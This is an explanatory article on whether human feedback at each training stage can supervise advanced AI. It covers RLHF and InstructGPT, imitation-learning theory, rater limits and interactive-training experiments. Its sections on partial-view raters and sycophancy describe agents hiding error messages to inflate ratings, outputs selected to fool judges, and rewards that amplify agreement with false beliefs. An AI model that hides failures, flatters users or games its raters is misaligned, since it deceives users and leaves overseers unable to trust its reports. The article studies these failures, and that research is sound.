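# Can Human Oversight at Every Stage of Training Supply the Signal Advanced AI Needs?

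## Where people enter the training of an AI system

In human-in-the-loop training, people supply part of the information a machine learning system learns from while it is still learning. They may show the system what to do, grade its attempts, correct them, interrupt them, choose between them, or approve an action before the system takes it. Developers use this approach to turn language models into usable assistants. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, also see it as a way to keep more capable systems under control. Supervision has become harder because AI systems now produce far more than people can read and do a growing number of things that their supervisors cannot reliably judge.

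A person in the training loop has a different role from a person who approves a finished system's actions. A bank clerk who must approve each payment an AI agent proposes can stop a bad one, but the agent may well propose it again tomorrow. The clerk's judgement changes the agent only if it enters the training signal, the information used to make a learning system's behaviours more or less likely.

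### Policy and reward

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system improves by trial and error. The system chooses each action using a policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. After acting, it receives a reward, a number that represents how well things went, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high reward become more likely. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge. The situation the system faces is the picture on the screen, the policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the reward is the game's score.

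A language model fits the same description. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. But it lacks a score. No program can compute how good a letter of condolence is, so somebody has to provide the score or a substitute for it.

### The stages of building a model

Developers build current models in stages, and the amount of human attention each training example gets differs enormously between stages.

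In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text for that model at more than ten trillion tokens, including synthetic text from earlier GPT models. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need more than 50,000 years to read it. People therefore shape pretraining in bulk, by choosing sources, labelling samples and writing filters that remove duplicates or harmful material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this work as potentially labour-intensive. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Some developers divide this stage further. The contents of *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published model, list pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts before any fine-tuning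 begins.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but from a small, curated set of examples of the behaviour its developers want. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage draws out and formats existing ability more than it adds new ability. People can write the examples. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work. Another model can also write them, and developers often train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

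Then the model starts to learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. It writes an answer or carries out a task and receives a reward for the result. People can grade these attempts directly, grade a sample beforehand and train a model on those grades to score the rest, or only write tests that a computer runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning, the step that relies on judgements of taste, when they train models for reasoning and agent work with checkable answers. It also notes that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. The examples people chose earlier therefore limit which attempts people or programs can grade later.

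People keep contributing to a model's training after its release, often without thinking of themselves as teachers. Developers study user feedback, fix problems and fine-tune again. OpenAI lists interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding product, among the data it may train on, subject to users' privacy settings. Paid workers also remain involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the final training signal comes from such people because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers publish little about how they make their most advanced models.

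### Forms of human signal

People take part in training most directly through demonstration, in which a person does the task and the system copies them. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to fly along a forest trail using footage from cameras a hiker wore, paired with the directions the hiker walked.

With a numerical rating, the person only grades the answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rate the overall quality of a model's answers from 1 to 7. With a comparison, the contractor uses no scale and picks the better of two answers, such as two summaries of a news article about parrots. With a correction, the person edits the answer, for instance to fix a wrong date. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that models might learn more efficiently from such edits than from comparisons,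 though they based their own method on comparisons.

People can also be involved while a system is attempting a task. In intervention, a person takes over from a learning system or blocks it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a quadcopter that experiments well above the ground, where a person has time to rescue it. In approval, the system proposes an action and waits for permission before taking it. Under this scheme, the office-cleaning robot that the paper uses as its running example would ask before trying a wet mop near an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot that is still exploring may propose too many actions, or act too fast, for people to check them all, so it has to recognise for itself which actions are risky enough to ask about.

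These forms differ greatly in the ability they require of a person and the information they give the system. A written demonstration specifies every word of an answer, but people can only demonstrate what they can do. A comparison of two answers provides at most one bit of information, but the person only has to tell which is better. Zhang and colleagues compare the person to a sports coach, who cannot match a professional athlete's performance but can still improve it. Much of the hope for supervising very capable systems rests on people being able to judge work they could not produce, though they must still be able to tell which of two attempts is better.

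### RLHF and the case of InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on comparisons. It grew out of a 2017 experiment with simulated robots and Atari games. The classic example of a language model trained this way is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made from GPT-3 in 2022. Far stronger models have since replaced it, but OpenAI published its training procedure in unusual detail.

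First, about 40 contractors, most of them chosen through a screening test, wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.

Next came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 further prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers from the models and ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, as its prediction of how highly a person would value the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices:

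P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula predicts that a contractor will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit the choices people made. The error on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, and the larger error shifts the scores further. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues set the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

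The comparisons were noisy. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of them, and to save money the researchers had most labelled only once. When the researchers trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the choice correctly about 70% of the time. That is close to the contractors' own rate of agreement, so r is a reasonable predictor of this group's preferences, though it does not measure whether an answer is true.

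In the last step the policy itself learned. The model received a prompt and wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training pushes up, on average, is

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, the one fine-tuned on demonstrations. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model was trained on a particular range of answers and becomes unreliable outside it. A policy that drifts far enough can produce text that scores well but that people would dislike. This is called over-optimisation, where the measured score keeps rising while true quality falls.

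The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. If the policy is a hundred times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty is 0.02 × log(100), or about 0.09 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.09 points means that people would prefer the answer about 52% of the time. A predicted advantage that small could therefore offset the penalty for a hundredfold change in behaviour. The penalty slows drift, but much still depends on the reward model being right. The main version of InstructGPT also kept training on ordinary pretraining text alongside the reward, because without it the model's scores fell on some standard language tests.

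The method worked very well by its own measure. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original with 175 billion. The model also learned what the contractors were told to reward. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that such hedging came partly from their instruction to contractors to favour answers that admit uncertainty.

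No person took part in the reinforcement learning step. The reward model scored all 256,000 attempts, which used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the cycle by having people compare answers from the newest policy and training a new reward model on those comparisons. They did so to some extent, but most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Most of the feedback was therefore offline, meaning that people gave it before the policy learned. With online feedback, people would have judged the current policy's answers while training continued.

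Timing, more than volume, would have made it hard for people to score answers during PPO. The published figures imply that contractors ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers when they made the comparisons, roughly as many as the reward model later scored in a training run. But PPO worked through batches of 512 answers, so a team of 40 would have had to read about 13 answers each, wait for the policy to change, and start again, 500 times over. A reward model removes the wait, but it also lets the policy change without anyone watching. Developers have since gone further by adding AI feedback, where another model judges the answers, and checkable rewards, where a program does.

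### Scalable oversight and its two limits

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, but they have not always meant the same thing by it. Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for a shortage of human attention. The designer can evaluate the true objective, for example by asking a person, but cannot do so often. For a cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy the owner would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. But a robot that learns only from visible dirt can score well by sweeping the mess under the rug. The researchers' main proposal was to show the system its true reward on a small fraction of attempts, perhaps ones it selects, and have it learn which easily checked signs predict that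 reward.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Under this definition, even a supervisor with unlimited time may get the answer wrong. BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, acknowledges that the field has no clear consensus on what the term includes.

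The coverage limit is that people cannot look at enough of what a system does, and the competence limit is that they cannot correctly judge what they do look at. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), makes nearly the same distinction when it attributes the problem of scalable oversight to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour.

The limits differ in whether more hours from the same people would remove them. Bowman and colleagues' experiments included one task of each kind. In one, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so more time would solve the problem. The other used exam questions, many of them from specialised subjects, and an extra hour on a question in an unfamiliar field does little for most people. The distinction isn't sharp, since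 someone with a year to spare could learn the subject, but nobody will delay a training run that long.

The distinction matters because fixing one limit can worsen the other. A reward model addresses limited coverage by extending a few hundred thousand human judgements to as many answers as the developer likes, but it also extends any systematic errors in those judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy can gain reward from any difference between what is good and what looks good to a rater. Collecting more judgements of the same quality would only make the policy better at fooling people.

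It is disputed whether the volume of AI output or its difficulty will limit human oversight first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. This is good evidence that coverage is already a problem for code reviewers. It applies only partly to training, because a training signal can work from a sample if the sample resembles the rest, while a reviewer who skips a file may miss the one flaw that matters.

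Human signal would suffice only if it withstood both limits at once and continued to do so as systems improve. People would need to see enough behaviour, and recently enough, that whatever judges the rest reaches the verdict they would have given, even on behaviour the policy acquired last week. They could make some mistakes, because independent errors largely cancel out. If three raters are each right 73% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 82% of the time. Shared errors do not cancel, so when all three believe the same confident falsehood, their majority vote is wrong too, and reinforcement learning will produce more of it.

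Bowman and colleagues require that non-experts be able to apply a method correctly on the first attempt, with no expert on hand to reveal their mistakes. A signal could improve on standard RLHF and still fail this test. Researchers can bring in an expert to check the result at the end of an experiment, but they would have no one to check a system that outperforms every expert.

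## What theory says a human signal can teach

The theoretical case for keeping people involved while a system learns began with imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert. For example, good drivers stay in the middle of the road, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. A system trained on these recordings is prone to compounding error, in which a small drift takes it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes worse choices and drifts further.

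### Copying an expert

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much worse than an expert a learner can do after copying fixed recordings of that expert. In a task of T steps, each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. If the learner disagrees with the expert a fraction ε of the time in the situations the expert visited, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 1,000, which is the highest total penalty possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

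The worst case is pessimistic, but milder cases are bad too. Ross and colleagues mention a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, and in use it sees its own last prediction. If there are only two possible items, one mistake makes everything after it wrong until a second mistake happens to put it right. The expected number of mistakes is

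T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 284 for the same 1,000 steps and error rate. If mistakes did not carry over, the learner would make one.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), brings the expert into training. The learner first copies some recordings, then attempts the task itself. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The learner retrains on all the answers collected so far and tries again. If it ends up disagreeing with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations it reaches, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is around 1, and the learner's total cost in the example is about 1 higher than the expert's, instead of up to 1,000 higher. When one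 wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

DAgger also needs many labels from the expert. In the worst case, its guarantee requires on the order of uT rounds of training. Here that means about 1,000 rounds with 1,000 situations to label in each, or a million labels for one task. Few people would label that many, so the coverage limit applies even to a method that works.

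Theorists have since found that much of DAgger's advantage depends on the conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models use the same loss in pretraining. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and the total reward for a task has a fixed range, the number of recordings it needs need not grow with the length of the task. Under these conditions, asking the expert questions during training brings no improvement in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert.

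But real learners often cannot represent their teachers exactly, for instance when a small model copies a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that errors can then grow with length again for every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including online methods like DAgger. DAgger may still help in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that in simulated tasks of 50 to 450 steps, plain copying got much worse as tasks became longer, while DAgger worsened less. For physical control, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure, which is a reason to change how people collect the demonstrations.

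The best recent argument for online feedback concerns experts who make slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert whose action at each step is replaced by noise with probability η, and ask what a learner needs to match the expert without the noise. If η is 1% and the task has 1,000 steps, only about one in 23,000 recordings of the expert contains no slips. The number of recordings the learner needs can grow by roughly the same factor, which increases exponentially with the length of the task. If the expert instead comments on the learner's own attempts, a slip spoils one answer but doesn't affect what happens next. The number of attempts needed then grows only polynomially with the length of the task, and in some cases not at all.

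Sriraman and colleagues tested this with models as the experts. In one experiment, a small network had to add 31 numbers step by step and give the remainder after division by 7, while its teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token. With their method, the network reached perfect accuracy. It learned nothing from copying the teacher's output or from standard online methods, even after more than a million interactions, so having a teacher was not enough without the right way to use its answers.

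A person who makes random slips can therefore train a system that does not make them. But these results all compare the learner with the expert, with or without slips, and none shows how a learner could acquire a skill the expert lacks.

### Judging what one cannot do

Judgement may offer a way past this ceiling, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a plan for supervising advanced AI that explicitly assumes people will find it easier, for many tasks, to judge a result than to work out how to achieve it. They mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that turned the game in its favour even though no human would have recommended it. A human demonstration could not have taught AlphaGo that move, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won the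 game.

Judging outcomes also does not require a person to know which actions lead to success, as demonstrating a task does. The learning algorithm can take on the difficult job of working out which of several hundred actions contributed to the outcome.

Leike later gave a fuller defence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's plans at the time. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Sports fans can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

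The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also shows only that reviewers apply similar standards, and the same misleading graph could impress them all.

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but it is very hard to check that a large number is the product of exactly two primes without knowing what they are. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that answering a yes/no question also takes no more work than judging an answer to it. They suggested asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to find. This works for the product of two primes, where the two factors are explanation enough. It works less well for claims that something is absent. A reviewer can confirm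 a bug in a program once someone points to it, but no single line of code shows that there are no other bugs. In debate, a form of AI assistance for judges, a second model has an incentive to point out flaws in the first model's answer.

A more serious objection is that training changes what the judge has to evaluate. A shopper choosing a phone is judging products that nobody designed to fool that particular shopper. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever the judge scores highly, which can include work that fools the judge. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post about having AI do alignment research, argued that evaluation stops being easier than generation for this reason. That goes too far as a general rule, since some checks are hard to fool however long the search goes on. But everyday experience of judging other people's work is a poor guide to judging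 work that an optimiser has selected to please us. Leike partly agrees; he says in his essay that it might be easier to rewrite a piece of code than to find a flaw that an AI system has hidden in it, especially if running the code is too dangerous.

### How much a verdict tells the learner

Even an honest and competent judge tells the learner much less than a demonstrator does. Information theory gives a way to measure this. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and a judge is right with probability p, one verdict carries

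1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A perfect judge provides 1 bit per verdict and a coin flip provides none. A judge who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one who is right 60% of the time provides 0.03. The weaker judge therefore has to give about 18 times as many verdicts to convey the same amount of information, provided the errors are independent. Even that assumes a learner that combines information across questions very efficiently. If a developer simply takes a majority vote on each question, it takes about 40 of the weaker judges to match one of the stronger.

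Paying for more judgments can overcome a factor of 18 or 40, though at great expense, but it can't fix errors that all the judges share. If every judge believes the same myths about 10% of the questions and is right about the rest, each is right 90% of the time, like the better judge above. But a thousand such judges teach the learner no more than one would.

The usual statistics do not distinguish these situations. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had a correct answer and the contractors erred independently, each was right about 84% of the time, which gives 0.36 bits of information per comparison. But contractors who shared some misconceptions could agree just as often while being wrong more often.

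### The claim of an error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that any system that learns only from human signals has an error floor, a minimum error that no amount of data, computing power or model size can remove. He attributes the floor to noise in people's labels, distortions in their preferences, and the limits of what they can express.

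His argument relies on a standard result called the data-processing inequality. The truth about a task affects what people tell the model, and what people tell the model affects what it learns. If the model has no other source, it cannot end up with more information about the truth than people's signals contained:

I(truth; model) ≤ I(truth; human signal)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Rate-distortion theory gives the lowest error rate possible with a given number of bits. For yes/no questions where both answers are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is 10% with 0.53 bits per question and 40% with 0.03 bits, which are the error rates of the two judges above. A model that gets one verdict on each question and has no other information cannot do better than its judge.

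The inequality is correct, and it matters when people cannot see an important difference. Suppose 30% of the programs in a group contain a serious bug, but every reviewer finds them indistinguishable from the rest. A model that learns only from the reviewers' verdicts cannot tell which programs have bugs, so it will be wrong about at least 30% of the group, even if more reviewers are added.

Only errors that survive averaging can create a permanent floor, and independent random errors cancel out as verdicts accumulate. Sriraman and colleagues proved that if the noiseless expert always takes one correct action, and that action stays more common than any particular wrong one, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the noiseless expert by asking for more feedback, even without knowing how noisy the expert is.

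Rodriguez Dominguez's argument also assumes that all the model's information about the truth comes through people. He states this assumption and shows that an independent channel, such as a unit test that catches a bug every reviewer missed, can lower the floor or remove it. In one of his experiments, a reward model that stood in for human judgement picked the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 100% when he gave enough weight to a second signal, which compared solutions with the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows only that access to the correct answer helps.

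The assumption is stricter than it sounds, because a model can learn things from a chemistry textbook in pretraining that none of its raters know. Rodriguez Dominguez reasonably counts such text as part of the human signal, but the error floor then depends on everything people have written down and could be far below the raters' error rate. This may help explain why strong models can outperform the weaker models that supervise them.

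The paper also has more basic problems. Its main theorem concludes that a system trained on human signals will fall short of the best possible performance by at least some positive amount. But the theorem assumes that whatever scores best on the human signal falls short by that same amount. The proof adds only that a system trained well enough will end up with what scores best. The important question is whether the gap exists for a particular task, and the theorem assumes that it does.

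The theorem about RLHF is false as stated. According to the theorem, if human bias differs at all between policies, the policy people rate highest is worse than the best one. Suppose policy A has a true value of 1 and policy B has a true value of 0. If people overrate A by half a point and judge B correctly, they score A at 1.5 and B at 0. The bias differs between the policies, but people still choose A, the better policy. They would also choose A if they underrated it by half a point. Bias leads people to choose a worse policy only when its size and direction change which policy they rate highest. The proof wrongly extends a relation that holds between equally good policies to all policies.

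The experiments on real human preferences do not support the claim. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three reward models on 1,000 human comparisons and tested them on 300 more. The models predicted people's choices 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With 300 test pairs, luck would typically move a score by about three points, so the weakest model's ten-point shortfall suggests a fault in the set-up. When he randomly flipped 40% of the training labels, which should have destroyed nearly all the information in them, that model's accuracy fell by only one point. Although he reports that more data could not close the gap, the largest model improved from 34.9% to 45.7% as its training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 16,000. Because its accuracy was still rising and still below chance, these results cannot show where a floor on error lies.

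The narrower claim still holds that a learner cannot learn a distinction from people's signals if people never make it, unless the learner can get it from another source.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

People can miss a distinction because they lack knowledge or because they did not see what happened. The second is common with AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions and then present a short report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways RLHF can go wrong when raters have only a partial view.

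A hypothetical agent installs software, and a rater sees only its log. Half of the installations fail. If the agent lets the error messages appear, the rater gives it 1 point for each success and 0 for each failure, so it averages 0.5. If it hides the error messages, every log looks clean and it averages 1. No more installations succeed, and the user no longer knows when something is broken. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent doesn't need a concept of deception to do this, because training reinforces whatever behavior produced the higher score.

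The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an agent puts effort into looking good that would be better spent elsewhere. Suppose a silent installation works, but the rater is only 80% sure it worked and gives it 0.8. The agent could produce a detailed log that removes all doubt but wastes some of the user's time. This would raise the rating to 0.9 but lower the true value from 1 to 0.9.

In principle, a developer who knew exactly what raters could see, and what they assumed about the rest, could correct for the gaps in their feedback. Lang and colleagues found that this recovers the true reward in some cases, but in others several rewards fit the same feedback equally well. Having people watch more of the process would help in both examples above, which is an argument for feedback during a task as well as after it. But it would not help raters who see every step and don't understand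 what they see.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is false, is the clearest case of a bias that people pass on through their judgements. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning makes sycophancy worse. They start from the policy that RLHF would produce if its last step worked perfectly. Under that policy, the probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty on drift, as in the formula for InstructGPT.

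Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.05 points higher than every correction, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means raters prefer the agreeing answer 51% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds of agreement over correction rise by a factor of exp(0.05/0.02), or about 12, so the trained model would agree 75% of the time.

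Real training stops short of this ideal, so the actual shift would probably be smaller. But the example shows why a bias too slight to notice among raters can be obvious in the model they train. Training can amplify the bias only if the starting model sometimes agrees with the false belief.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, in general, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers, where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger training pressure. Under weak pressure, the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, rare answers with very high scores can determine the result. Suppose all answers that correct the user score 0.01, while 99% of answers that agree score 0 and the other 1% score 0.2. Agreeing answers score lower on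 average, so weak pressure reduces sycophancy. But at a β of 0.02, the rare high-scoring answers raise agreement from 20% to 97%. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to fall. This is a form of over-optimisation, and it can happen even when the reward model is right about nearly every answer.

The bias comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Its direction depends on the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement across these pairs, rather than on which answer the majority chooses. If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they choose agreement in 54% of cases overall, but the average log-odds is negative, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. A few blatant errors that raters firmly reject can therefore outweigh many mild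 preferences for flattery. This holds if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well, and Shapira and colleagues also give a version that allows for some misfit.

To measure how often real reward models have this bias, the study added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So human preferences teach models to correct people more often than not, but teach sycophancy on a large minority of questions. The share may differ for answers a model writes without being told which side to take.

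Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 0.05-point gap, a penalty of 0.05 would bring agreement back to 20%. They proved that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which requires somebody to know which beliefs are false, and nobody may know this on the hardest questions. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since people tend to share their own misconceptions. A developer could test this cheaply by having someone else judge the same answers.

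Whether more feedback helps depends on how often human raters make the same mistakes and how much they fail to see. Theory cannot determine either quantity, and agreement among raters does not reveal them, because raters who share a mistake also agree. To measure them, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know independently of the raters. They also need to repeat the measurements during training, because reinforcement learning selects answers that please the rater, and a rater who was reliable on earlier answers may be less reliable on these.

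## Experiments in which a person supervises an agent as it learns

Games and robot tasks let researchers check human supervision against a known answer. A game has a score, and a robot task such as plugging in a cable either succeeds or fails. Researchers can hide this information from an agent, have it learn from a person instead, and then see how well it does. The first of these experiments used agents far weaker than current ones but tested most of the ways of involving people that robot researchers still use.

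### Rating an agent while it acts

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches an agent and presses one key when it does something good and another when it does something bad. Knox and Stone (2009) described a version called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the rating the person would give to action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

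If the agent predicts a rating of 0.2 and the person gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the agent raises its prediction by a fraction of that error. The agent keeps its prediction unchanged if the person presses nothing, because the person may have looked away. In fast tasks, the agent also has to guess which action the person was rating. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds, so they excluded actions from the 0.2 seconds before each rating and spread the rating over the actions shortly before then.

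An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up the rewards it expects over the rest of the task. A TAMER agent considers only the next rating, on the assumption that the person has already thought about the long-term consequences. It learns quickly because it doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions led to a success, but it plans no further ahead than its trainer does.

Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, while the methods Knox and Stone compared them with cleared five or fewer. But most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent play any better. A genetic algorithm that learned from the game's own score cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Some of this gap may be due to TAMER's simple linear model rather than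 the trainers.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network that takes the game's screen as input. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling and gave it roughly 1,000 ratings. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents outplayed the person who had trained them. Several methods that learned from the score alone had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training.

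So a person can train an agent to do a task better than they can, which fits the argument that judging is easier than doing. Bowling is a very easy case, though. The trainers had played only two recorded games each, so their scores were not hard to beat. They also tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen before giving a rating, so their ratings nearly copied the game's score.

### Ratings that depend on what the agent did before

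TAMER assumes that a person's rating of an action doesn't depend on how the agent behaved earlier. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate that way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight across the forbidden squares for some workers, took a safe but roundabout route for others, and took the best route for the rest. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route.

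The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog's first step in the third round was the same in every case, but its rating depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. The step averaged +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. The workers were apparently rating whether the dog had improved.

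Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves like this, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect from s if it just behaves as usual. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a dog can take a bad route worth 0, a roundabout route worth 5 or the best route, worth 10. The roundabout route has an advantage of about +5 while the dog nearly always takes the bad route, and −5 once it has learned to take the best one.

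MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. When the person gives a rating f, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Praise therefore makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, whatever ratings the person gave in the past. If the ratings match the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better. The person has to estimate the agent's usual behaviour by watching it, since they cannot look inside.

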